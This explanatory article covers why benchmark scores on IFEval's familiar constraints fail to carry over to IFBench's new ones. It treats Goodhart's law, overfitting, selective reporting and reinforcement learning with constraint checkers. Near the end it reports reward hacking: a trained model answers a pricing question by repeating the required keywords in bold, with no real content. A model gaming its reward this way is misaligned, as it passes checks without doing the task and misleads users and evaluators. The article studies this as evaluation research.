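# When high benchmark scores on common test cases do not carry over to rarer ones

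## What it means for a test score not to carry over

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers and companies use to compare AI models. The items may be school mathematics problems, bug reports from software projects or photographs to label, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) review about 100 studies critical of benchmarks. They describe benchmark scores as central to the release and marketing of new AI tools, and they expect regulators to use the scores in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act.

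A score carries over if the model does about as well on new items that require the same ability. If it does worse, the score gap is its score on the familiar test minus its score on the new or rarer one, in percentage points. For example, the familiar test could be IFEval, which covers 25 kinds of checkable writing instruction, and the new one IFBench, which covers 58 others.

The new items are often of a kind that is rarer in the benchmark, in the model's training data, or in both. Rarity in the training data is a reason to expect the model to be weak on that kind. Rarity in the benchmark is not, but it means that any weakness will barely affect the score.

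Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, so that its output better fits a large collection of examples. A language model at first only continues text, and post-training turns it into one that follows instructions and solves problems. In one type of post-training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a task and earns a reward when a program confirms that the answer is correct or meets the stated requirements. Developers can therefore easily turn any benchmark that a program can mark into a training exercise. Once they train towards a score, it is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable when it is made a target.

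### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the definition of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities that the banks had picked as targets. In a paper for a conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia identifies this paper as the first reference to the law. In a later account, reposted on a central-banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls it a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation.

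The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes students less the more everyone expects them to get one. AI researchers call the same problem in benchmarks saturation, meaning that leading models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29.

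Strathern's sentence does not specify how a measure stops being a good one. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, using a goal G that someone cares about and a proxy M that they can observe. For a benchmark, G is the ability it is meant to measure and M is the score.

- *Regressional.* The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so whoever selects for a high M also selects for lucky noise. A company that tests twenty versions of a model and releases the top scorer has partly picked the luckiest.
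- *Extremal.* At extreme values of M, the relationship that held at ordinary values no longer does. Between 40% and 80% a higher score may reflect better mathematics, while between 98% and 99% it may reflect agreement with mistakes in the answer key.
- *Causal.* Someone raises M by a route that does not pass through G. Teaching a model to lay out its answers exactly as the marking program expects will raise its score and leave its mathematics where it was.
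- *Adversarial.* A second party with aims of its own exploits the measure. The authors of a coding test want to find the most capable model, and a company that wants a headline commissions practice problems that imitate the test.

The regressional effect is the mildest, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that it is unavoidable because every inexact measure has some noise in it. The other three depend on circumstances. Any of the four could explain why a model does well on one test and poorly on the next, so Ulurmak and Kurban treat the categories as possible explanations and ask for evidence of the mechanism before anyone applies a label.

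### How an average hides the rare cases

Most benchmark scores are averages, and an average weights each kind of item by how often it occurs. If $w_g$ is the share of items of kind $g$, and $a_g$ is the model's accuracy on that kind, the score is

$$S = \sum_g w_g \times a_g$$

where the shares add up to 1. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, of which 450 are of a common kind and 50 of a rare kind. A model gets 98% of the common items right and 40% of the rare ones. Its developer then makes a change that perfects the common items and damages the rare ones.

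| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Common items (90% of the benchmark) | 98% (441 of 450) | 100% (450 of 450) |
| Rare items (10% of the benchmark) | 40% (20 of 50) | 30% (15 of 50) |
| Benchmark score | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy for a user whose requests are half rare | 69% | 65% |

The published score rises by 0.8 points because the model gets nine more common items right and only five more rare ones wrong. The user's requests are split evenly between common and rare, so a gain of 2 points on common items and a loss of 10 on rare ones average out to a fall of 4. Anyone with more than one rare request in six is worse off after the change.

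With these weights, a one-point gain on the common items offsets a nine-point loss on the rare ones. Perfecting the common items added 1.8 points to the developer's score. Raising the rare ones from 40% to 58% would have added the same amount, but would likely have taken much more work, for which the score gives no extra credit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law from a strong one. Under the weak form, increasing the measure further doesn't help the true goal. Under the strong form, it does harm, as it did to the user in the example. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

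The same formula shows that two models with the same score can differ widely in accuracy for a given user. A model with 92.2% accuracy on both common and rare items would tie with the original model on this benchmark but be 23 points more accurate for the user whose items are half rare. The benchmark also gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy on rare items. With 50 of them, an observed accuracy of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so a developer who looked at the rare items separately could easily miss the drop from 40% to 30%.

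### Measured performance and capability

A model's measured performance is how it did on particular items under particular conditions, while its capability is what it can do across a whole range of cases, including untested ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report measured performance as if it were capability. For example, they credit a model that does well on mathematics problems with mathematical reasoning.

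That inference is sound only as far as the items represent the range. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and describes the items in any benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Its example is AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without a calculator. AIME problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence about arithmetic with large numbers. Random sampling from a defined range of tasks would help, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used it for any of their items. More than a third drew at least some of their items from data that was easily available.

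To avoid fooling themselves, developers commonly test a model on held-out items, which are kept out of training and out of the choices made during development. This catches memorised answers, but it does not widen the range of cases, because held-out items from the same source have the same mix of common and rare kinds. In the example above, the score on them would also have been 93.0%. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) gives a related result for cases where people alter their own data to suit a formula that makes predictions about them. The standard check, which fits the formula on one part of the existing data and tests it on another, does not detect the resulting error. Checking whether a score carries over requires a second test that is deliberately different from the first.

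A test score can also understate what a model can do. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, note that a model trained on one conversation format may fail badly when a test presents the same questions as raw text. They trust rankings that stay stable across many tests more than any single score.

### Gaming without intent

A benchmark score can diverge from the ability it is meant to measure even when everyone involved acts in good faith. Words such as "gaming" suggest that developers set out to cheat. Some may, and they do have an incentive to seek high scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI.

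The simplest reason a high score may not carry over is that the model was trained on data similar to the benchmark. A team that wants a model to be good at mathematics collects mathematics problems, and those that are easiest to find and grade look much like the ones in benchmarks. The model improves first, and perhaps only, on that style of problem.

A model overfits to a benchmark when it improves on that benchmark's own items or patterns but not on other tests of the same ability. This can happen through tuning, even if no test item enters the training data. Developers try many settings and data mixtures, test each version and keep what scores best, so information about the test reaches the model through their decisions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this adaptive overfitting.

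Selective reporting also inflates scores. Suppose twenty versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 90%, and each makes its mistakes independently on a 500-item test. The best of the twenty will score about 92.5% on average, and will fall back to about 90% on a fresh test of the same kind. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes a documented case from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Some companies privately tested many variants there and published only the best. They did this deliberately, but a research team that announces its best result inflates its score in the same way without meaning to.

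### Five explanations for a lower score

A lower score on a new test is not by itself evidence that a model relied on familiar patterns. Any score gap has five possible explanations, and several may be true at once.

- *Unfamiliar patterns.* The model learned habits that work on the frequent kinds of item and break on rare ones. Good evidence for this comes from pairs of items that differ only in how familiar they are, and that people with the relevant skill find equally easy.
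- *Harder items.* The new test may simply demand more: longer problems, more steps, finer distinctions. People who write new questions often make them harder, sometimes on purpose, because a test that every model passes is of little use. A rare kind of item can be intrinsically hard as well, and then the 40% in the worked example would reflect difficulty as much as rarity. Human scores on both tests help to separate the two.
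- *Contamination.* This is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, and it works in the opposite direction from the others, since the old score was too high and the new one may be about right. It can leave traces. Landgrebe and Smith describe an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could still guess what it was, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable across all types of contamination, so a clean result on such a check settles little.
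- *Faulty items.* The answer key may be wrong, the question ambiguous or the marking program too strict. El Filali and Bedar give the case of a task that leaves out a file path which the marking program later assumes, so that the model fails for not having guessed it. New tests have had fewer users to find such mistakes. Old tests have faults too, and a model trained on similar material may have learned to give the answer that the key wrongly expects.
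- *Chance.* A model with a true accuracy of 90% will usually score anywhere between about 87% and 93% on 500 random items. Across two such tests, a gap of up to nearly 4 points can arise with no difference in the model or in the difficulty of the items. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Chance cannot produce a 20-point gap on tests of this size, but it can easily produce a 2-point one, and it matters most where a researcher has split a test into small groups of rare items.

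## Instruction following: from 25 familiar constraints to 58 new ones

People who ask a chatbot for a piece of writing often add constraints on its form or content, such as a word limit or a ban on bullet points. The most popular test of whether language models obey such constraints is IFEval, which a team at Google published in November 2023. By 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on it. That year a second test, IFBench, kept the format but replaced the constraints, and leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The IFBench paper concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval. There is good evidence that some had, but the new constraints were also harder.

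### How IFEval works

IFEval has 541 prompts, each of which asks for some text and sets one to three constraints on it. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) draws these constraints from a list of 25 templates, which are constraints with blanks to fill, such as "at least N words". Each template comes with a checker, a short program that tests whether an answer satisfies the constraint. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The checker counts the words but doesn't check whether the answer names the right person.

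To make the prompts, the researchers added randomly chosen constraints to simple requests. They used a language model to help remove contradictory combinations and reword the rest, then edited each result themselves. They varied the wording because a model might otherwise do well by recognising one phrasing of a constraint.

The benchmark has a strict and a loose score. The strict score checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, which fails some answers that a person would accept. For example, if a letter has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the letter fails because of the asterisks that mark the bold type. The loose score also checks versions of the answer with the asterisks, the first line or the last line removed, in every combination. The answer passes if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. This can let through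 answers that should fail, such as one that is slightly too long until its last line is removed.

The strict and loose scores can each count single constraints or whole prompts. A prompt passes only if the answer meets all its constraints. In the original paper, GPT-4 passed 76.9% of prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one. PaLM 2 Small, a Google model, passed 43% and 47%.

A few items are faulty. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes a prompt that requires the model to repeat a sentence containing commas without using any commas. Another requires at least four "#" characters, but its checker can count only the letters a to z.

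### Which constraints make up the average

The 541 prompts contain 834 constraints in all. Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *M-IFEval*, counted how often each template occurs.

| Group | Templates, with number of uses | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | forbidden words 49, keyword frequency 42, required keywords 39, letter frequency 33 | 19.5% |
| Format | highlighted sections 48, title 37, bullet points 31, JSON (a data format) 17, labelled sections 14, choice from given options 10 | 18.8% |
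| Length | sentences 52, words 52, paragraphs 27, paragraphs with one set first word 12 | 17.1% |
| Letter case | all lowercase 39, all capitals 25, number of words in capitals 25 | 10.7% |
| Start and end | answer in quotation marks 41, set closing phrase 26 | 8.0% |
| Punctuation | no commas 66 | 7.9% |
| Combination | repeat the request first 41, two separate responses 24 | 7.8% |
| Content | placeholders 27, postscript 26 | 6.4% |
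| Language | answer in a given language 31 | 3.7% |

No single template dominates. The ban on commas is the most common, with more than six times as many uses as the rarest template, and the five most common templates account for about a third of the total. Still, how often a template appears affects how much a developer gains by improving on it. Dussolle and colleagues tested eight models in English, Spanish, French and Japanese. On average, the models obeyed the ban on commas 90% of the time and the JSON constraint 68%. At those rates, a developer whose model learned to obey the ban on commas every time would gain between six and seven more correct uses in IFEval. Doing the same for JSON would gain between five and six, even though the models were much weaker at it.

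Models can do well on templates that are rare in IFEval. The models followed the labelled-sections template 98% of the time, although IFEval uses it only 14 times. A much bigger imbalance is that the score covers only 25 templates and leaves out every other constraint a user might think of. Zhou and colleagues chose the 25 because they thought them easy to verify or common in real use, and noted that anyone could easily extend the list.

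### Practice material from the template list

Because the list and the checkers were public, a developer could use them to produce any amount of practice material. Nvidia's team did so, according to its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). They took random prompts written by a language model, such as a request for an essay on machine learning, and added to each a constraint generated from IFEval's templates, such as a requirement that the response have three paragraphs. Some prompts applied the constraint to a whole conversation, and others asked the model to revise an earlier answer to fit it.

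The team then collected several answers to each prompt from different versions of the model. Where a Python program could check the constraint, it sorted the answers into correct and incorrect ones. The team used pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to train the model to prefer the correct one.

None of this requires any IFEval prompts, so a search of the training data for copied test items could find none. The Nvidia team wanted a model that follows instructions, and IFEval provided a convenient list of instructions and a way to check them. But the model practised the same 25 kinds of constraint that the benchmark later scored.

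### Tülu 3's unseen suite

The first good evidence on whether such practice carries over came from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of models that the institute built by further training Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers used one set of benchmarks, including IFEval, to guide development, and did not look at scores on a second set until the models were finished.

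The unseen benchmark for instruction following was IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution"), a new set of 52 constraints, none of them among IFEval's 25. The Tülu 3 team got some of the ideas by asking a group of researchers and wrote the rest itself. The finished Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on IFEval-OOD. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 80.6% and 26.1%. The 70-billion-parameter versions still scored low on the new constraints, with 27.8% for Tülu 3 and 34.5% for Llama. The Tülu 3 paper concluded that models generally overfit to IFEval.

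A gap between scores on two tests can't establish that, because the second test may be harder. But in an experiment that avoids this problem, Lambert and colleagues repeated the first stage of training without the "persona" data, a collection of synthetic exercises in precise instruction following, mathematics and coding. The table compares that model with the regular one at successive stages of training.

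| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFEval-OOD | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, without persona data | 53.6% | 18.0% | 35.6 |
| First stage, with persona data | 72.8% | 17.6% | 55.2 |
| After training on preferred answers | 81.1% | 23.9% | 57.2 |
| Finished model | 82.4% | 24.3% | 58.1 |

The persona data raised the IFEval score by 19 points but did not raise the score on IFEval-OOD, which tests unseen constraints. Difficulty can't explain the difference, because both tests stayed the same and the small model later improved on IFEval-OOD. The next stage of training, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, raised the IFEval-OOD score by 6 points and the IFEval score by 8.

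This is overfitting to a benchmark. But it is only one experiment on one small model, and the researchers removed the mathematics and coding exercises along with those on constraints. The persona data also doesn't explain most of the gap, because the model trained without it was already 36 points worse on the new constraints.

### How the authors built IFBench

IFBench grew out of this work. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Tülu 3, introduced it in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). They wrote 58 constraint templates that do not appear in IFEval. They collected ideas from people who use language models and added others to cover skills they considered basic, such as counting and copying. They kept only constraints that a short Python function could check.

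For most of the templates, the researchers attached the filled-in constraint to a real user request from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used a part of WildChat that had not been released, so no model could have been trained on these prompts through the public version. Human annotators then checked that each request and constraint were compatible, since a constraint about code makes no sense in a request for a summary. The result was 300 prompts in seven categories: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, copy and custom. The custom prompts are complete tasks, such as counting from 10 to 50 and printing only the multiples of 7.

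Some of the constraints were already public. Lambert and colleagues had published six examples from IFEval-OOD in 2024, and all six appear in IFBench.

Some of the 58 are close relatives of constraints in IFEval. IFEval has a minimum or maximum number of words, and IFBench has a range. Others are a good deal stranger:

- The response must contain two declarative sentences for every question.
- Each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, returning to A after Z.
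- The response must include at least ten palindromes of five or more letters.

The main results use a single request and a single response, as in IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues give scores on both tests for three small models that are free to download.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 82.4% | 28.9% | 53.5 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7% | 16.7% | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7% | 31.3% | 43.4 |

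Chance can't account for gaps of this size. *ComplexIF* (2026) puts the margin of error for a score near 45% on IFBench's 300 prompts at 5.6 points either way. That margin does matter when comparing models. Tülu 3 led Qwen by almost 8 points on IFEval but trailed it by 2 on IFBench. The 2-point deficit may be noise, but Tülu 3 did not keep its lead on IFBench.

### Overfitting or harder constraints

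Pyatkin and colleagues argue that because the task and scoring method are the same in both tests, the lower scores on IFBench must come from the change of constraints. They infer that most models overfit to a small set of constraints and can't generalise as well to unseen ones. But the new constraints differ in difficulty as well as familiarity. Pyatkin and colleagues say they also aimed to include challenging ones, and writing a paragraph with ten palindromes is harder than writing one without commas. Even a model with no special practice on either list would therefore be expected to do worse on IFBench.

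The scores by category suggest that IFBench is harder because of the constraints themselves, not the number in each prompt. Only 44 of IFBench's 300 prompts have two constraints, according to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), and the rest have one. Before its final stage of training, Tülu 3 8B satisfied 45% of the constraints on counts, 35% of those on format, 13% of those on sentences and 7% of those on words. None of these constraints is on IFEval's list, so newness alone can't explain the differences between categories, although some of the count and format constraints resemble old ones.

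GPT-4's first IFEval result is also evidence that not every high score comes from overfitting. Zhou and colleagues collected its answers in November 2023, the same month they published the list of constraints, so OpenAI could hardly have trained it on that list. It still passed 77% of the prompts, so a strong model could evidently handle most of the 25 constraints without special training. Running the same version of GPT-4 on IFBench would show roughly how much harder the new test is for a model trained on neither.

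A better control would train two copies of one model, the first on the old templates and the second on the new ones, and give both tests to both copies. Let $D$ be the number of points by which the new test is harder, and $F$ the number of points a model gains from practising a test's own templates. With the score gap always taken as old test minus new test, the two copies would show

$$G_{\text{old}} = D + F, \qquad G_{\text{new}} = D - F$$

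so that

$$D = \frac{G_{\text{old}} + G_{\text{new}}}{2}, \qquad F = \frac{G_{\text{old}} - G_{\text{new}}}{2}$$

Suppose the first copy scored 80% on the old test and 30% on the new one, and the second copy scored 60% and 50%. The gaps would be 50 and 10 points. Their average, 30 points, would be the effect of difficulty, and the other 20 points of the first gap would be the effect of familiarity. This assumes that practice is worth the same on both tests, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but the two gaps would still be much more informative than one.

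The Tülu 3 experiment carries out roughly half of this design. It compares a model that had the extra practice with one without it, and the practice accounts for about 20 points of a 55-point gap. The other 35 points come from some mixture of harder constraints and familiarity with IFEval's patterns that the model picked up elsewhere.

Comparing the two models also helps a little in explaining the lower scores on IFBench. Tülu 3's score drops 10 points more than Qwen's between IFEval and IFBench. The margin of error on that difference is about 9 points, so it is probably real. Greater difficulty would tend to lower both models' scores, so it doesn't readily explain why Tülu 3's fell more. Heavier training on IFEval's templates would explain it, and Lambert and colleagues did release a reinforcement-learning dataset built around IFEval.

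Another approach is to write new constraints that people find easy. When Dussolle and colleagues extended IFEval to Spanish, French and Japanese, they added 22 constraints specific to those languages and tried to make each one easy for a native speaker. GPT-4o scored 88.6% on the English IFEval and 64.8% on the new constraints, while OpenAI's o1 scored 86.7% and 77.5%. These gaps of 24 and 9 points are much smaller than those in the table above, though the models were also stronger.

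The failures were concentrated in a few constraints. All eight models always included a Spanish question mark and wrote French without numerals when asked. They never produced the required number of the letter ñ, and on average they avoided katakana, a Japanese script, only 14% of the time. Some tasks that are easy for people were hard for the models, perhaps because language models process text in chunks that are often longer than a letter. A fair control would therefore need models without special practice as well as human volunteers. The Spanish constraints also had as few as four prompts each, and the change of language further complicates the results.

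The score gap alone is therefore not enough to show that most models overfit to IFEval. The experiment with and without persona data shows overfitting directly for Tülu 3 8B. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, so they were far from reliable on constraints outside IFEval, but the scores don't show why.

### From below 50% to above 80%

IFBench did not stay difficult for long. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, had included it in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. On June 16, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had removed IFBench from the index because of saturation but would keep running the test on new models. Its results page, *IFBench Benchmark*, lists xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by another Grok model and MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9%. On 300 prompts, the gap between first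 and second place is about one prompt.

Neither page explains why the scores rose. There are at least three plausible causes, and they have different implications for the dispute about overfitting.

One possible explanation for the rise is reasoning. By 2026, many leading models reasoned at length in writing before they answered, which let them draft a text, count its words and correct it. That should help with many of the constraints in IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues reported a hint of this in 2025, when the models they had trained specially on constraints outperformed most leading models but not o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. If reasoning explains most of the rise, the low scores of 2025 were due in large part to the difficulty of the constraints.

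Developers may also have trained their models on the test constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues published the 58 templates and their checkers, along with 29 other constraints intended for training. If training on the 29 improved a model's score on the 58, that would show that the model generalises. Training directly on the 58 would repeat what happened with IFEval but could produce the same score, so the score alone would not be enough to tell which set a developer had used.

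The third cause is general progress, since larger and better-trained models tend to do better on most tests, including those nobody has targeted. How much each cause contributed is unknown and probably varies between developers.

To find out whether the new scores carry over, researchers would need another set of unfamiliar constraints that are no harder than the 58. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) provides new constraints, but their difficulty is not matched to the 58. It tests models on drafting whole documents, and some of its tasks apply every constraint to the entire text, as IFEval and IFBench do. On these tasks, nine models tested in 2026 averaged between 0.60 and 0.84 out of 1, where the score is a weighted share of the constraints satisfied.

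Those averages leave plenty of room for improvement, but they are hard to compare with a percentage on IFBench because many of the constraints concern the document's content, and a language model judges whether the text meets them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also averaged 0.71 on these whole-document tasks, the same as the much weaker GPT-5 nano. On tasks that assign each constraint to a particular section of the document, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 and GPT-5 nano 0.59. Something about the whole-document tasks lowers the stronger model's score in particular, and Goldstein and colleagues found that the number of constraints does not explain it.

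## Training models on the constraint checkers

The checkers that score IFEval and IFBench can also be used to train models. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded Tülu 3 8B each time its answer passed a checker, which raised its IFEval score from 81% to 92%. The training also carried over to constraints outside IFEval, raising the model's score on IFBench, which uses different constraints, from 26% to 45%. But the model became worse at answering general requests, and it sometimes satisfied every constraint without answering the question.

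### How a checker becomes a reward

Pyatkin and colleagues took ordinary requests from the public Tülu 3 training data and attached one or more constraints to each. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 templates and from IFTrain, their list of 29 new training templates. Most of their runs used 60,000 to 100,000 of these prompts.

They trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Each round of training has four steps:

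1. The model writes 16 different answers to one prompt.
2. The checkers test each answer against every constraint in the prompt.
3. The training program adds up the results to get a reward for each answer.
4. GRPO adjusts the model to make the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

For a prompt with $n$ constraints, the reward in the third step is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \times m_i \times w_i$$

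where $v_i$ is the result of the checker for constraint $i$, and $m_i$ and $w_i$ are a multiplier and a weight that the developer can set. If a pass counts as 1 and the multipliers and weights are all 1, an answer that satisfies two of three constraints earns a reward of 2.

In the fourth step, GRPO computes how far each reward lies from the average of its group:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_{16})}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_{16})}$$

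Suppose a prompt has one constraint and 4 of the 16 answers satisfy it. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every answer gets zero. The model therefore learns only from prompts where some answers pass and others fail. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* also makes this point.

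The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer deals with the request.

### What kind of practice helped

Pyatkin and colleagues varied the training data in four ways to see what the model learned from it.

They trained models on all 29 IFTrain templates plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on the number of IFEval templates. Training on IFEval's templates therefore mainly helped on IFEval, as in the earlier Tülu 3 experiment with persona data.

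The experiments varied the maximum number of constraints per training prompt from one to six. A maximum of five or six worked better than a maximum of three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts have at most two.

**Number ranges.** A template such as "at most N sentences" can use many values of N. One run trained on values outside the test range. For this template, N was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. This run consistently scored lower on IFEval than a second run trained on the test range. A third run, trained on a wider range that included the test range, did about as well as the second and often better.

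The result suggests that the model partly learned particular numbers instead of the general rule. But few answers are longer than 20 sentences, so the model may have passed nearly every time in training, which would have given GRPO little training signal.

An experiment removed one category of IFEval constraint at a time from the training data. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while removing letter-case or format constraints barely affected it. That small effect is weak evidence that skill transfers between categories, because the starting model already satisfied 83% of the letter-case constraints and 94% of the format ones, which left less to learn than for keywords (79%) and length (69%).

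### How new the test constraints were

The full recipe produced the largest gains. It started from the version of Tülu 3 8B that had already been trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Tülu 3 8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFBench | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| IFBench, constraints on words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| IFBench, constraints on sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| IFBench, constraints on format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
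| IFBench, constraints on counts | 45.3% | 53.1% |

The score gap between the two tests shrank from 56 points to 48. If the model had only memorised how to handle IFEval's templates, its IFBench score would not have risen by 19 points.

However, some IFBench constraints closely resemble those in IFTrain, even though the lists are separate. One template, which requires a keyword as a given word of a given sentence, is in both lists in almost the same words. Several others are similar. For example, IFTrain includes a constraint that requires one palindrome, and the IFBench version requires ten. Another constraint requires the model to copy a span of text, located by character number in IFTrain and by word number in IFBench. Some of the gain therefore comes from practice on near-copies of the test constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues do not report separate scores for these constraints, so it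 is unclear how much of the gain this explains.

### Two GRPO runs with very different gains

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better answer in each of a fixed set of pairs. They collected answers from five other models and paired answers that satisfied every constraint with answers that broke at least one. They trained with both methods on the same 31,751 prompts.

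| Starting model and method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training, DPO | 76.89% | 25.2% |
| Before preference training, GRPO | 85.77% | 28.6% |
| After preference training, DPO | 79.67% | 29.3% |
| After preference training, GRPO | 89.65% | 30.6% |

When training started from the preference-trained model, GRPO beat DPO by 10 points on IFEval, which tests familiar constraints, but by only 1.3 on IFBench. IFBench has 300 prompts, so 1.3 points is about four prompts, a difference that could easily be chance.

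The last row of this table is hard to reconcile with the full recipe. Both runs used GRPO on the same starting model and reached about 90% on IFEval, but one scored 30.6% on IFBench and the other 44.6%.

The most likely reason is the choice of prompts. The matched comparison needed a fully correct answer for every prompt, so it could use only prompts that at least one of the five models had got right. These were mostly easy, with 54% of the fully correct answers coming from prompts with one constraint and 2% from prompts with five. The full recipe had no such filter and probably used two or three times as many prompts. Scoring may also account for a few points, since the matched comparison uses the strict score and the main results appear to use the loose one. No experiment separates these causes. Still, a developer who looked only at IFEval would have seen little difference between the two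 models, although one generalised fairly well and the other hardly at all.

### Reasoning and the RAIF claim

The highest IFBench scores came from models that reasoned before answering. Pyatkin and colleagues trained base models, which had learned only to continue text, to write out their reasoning first. They allowed these models 10,240 tokens (short chunks of text) per response instead of 2,048. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.1% on IFBench and Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.7%, compared with 44.6% and 45.9% when training started from their post-trained versions. On IFEval, the reasoning models scored one to four points lower than the others.

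Qin, Li and colleagues at Tencent (2025) make a stronger claim for reasoning in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, which introduces a training method called RAIF. They used a language model to generate about 13,000 varied instructions, some with constraints that apply only under certain conditions or in a certain order. Programs checked some constraints, and a language model judged others, such as tone. The team added mathematics problems to encourage reasoning, and skipped a prompt whenever the model's answers with reasoning were all worse than its answers without it.

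Qin and colleagues conclude from IFBench, where all six of their models improved, that RAIF does not overfit to IFEval's constraints. Their IFEval results make this claim less convincing.

| Model | Change on IFEval | Change on IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | −0.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −2.8 | +1.3 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +13.9 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen-1.5B | +21.6 | +2.5 |
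| DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | +10.5 | +6.3 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | +13.1 | +5.8 |

The two Qwen2.5 models did not improve on IFEval, so they can't have gained from overfitting to it, but their gains on IFBench are only four to six prompts. The other four models gained 10 to 22 points on IFEval and 1 to 6 on IFBench. IFBench is harder, so the same improvement in skill might raise scores less there, but partial overfitting would produce the same pattern.

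Qin and colleagues also contrast RAIF with Tülu 3, which they say got worse on unfamiliar constraints after reinforcement learning. But Lambert and colleagues reported a slight rise, from 23.9% to 24.3%.

It is also unclear how much the varied instructions contributed. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training on mathematics problems alone raised the average over seven instruction-following benchmarks, which did not include IFBench, from 68.3 to 72.1. Training on the varied instructions alone lowered it to 64.8, and training on both raised it to 73.4. RAIF is evidence of a modest improvement on new constraints, but it does not rule out overfitting.

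### What the reward leaves out

Training Tülu 3 on the checkers with the full recipe lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5% to 21.3%. In that benchmark, a language model compares answers to general requests with those of a reference model. Tülu 3's scores on knowledge and school mathematics fell by only one or two points.

Pyatkin and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. The prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. It also requires at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times, and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model's answer consists of those five words in bold type, repeated over and over, with nothing about flowers or prices.

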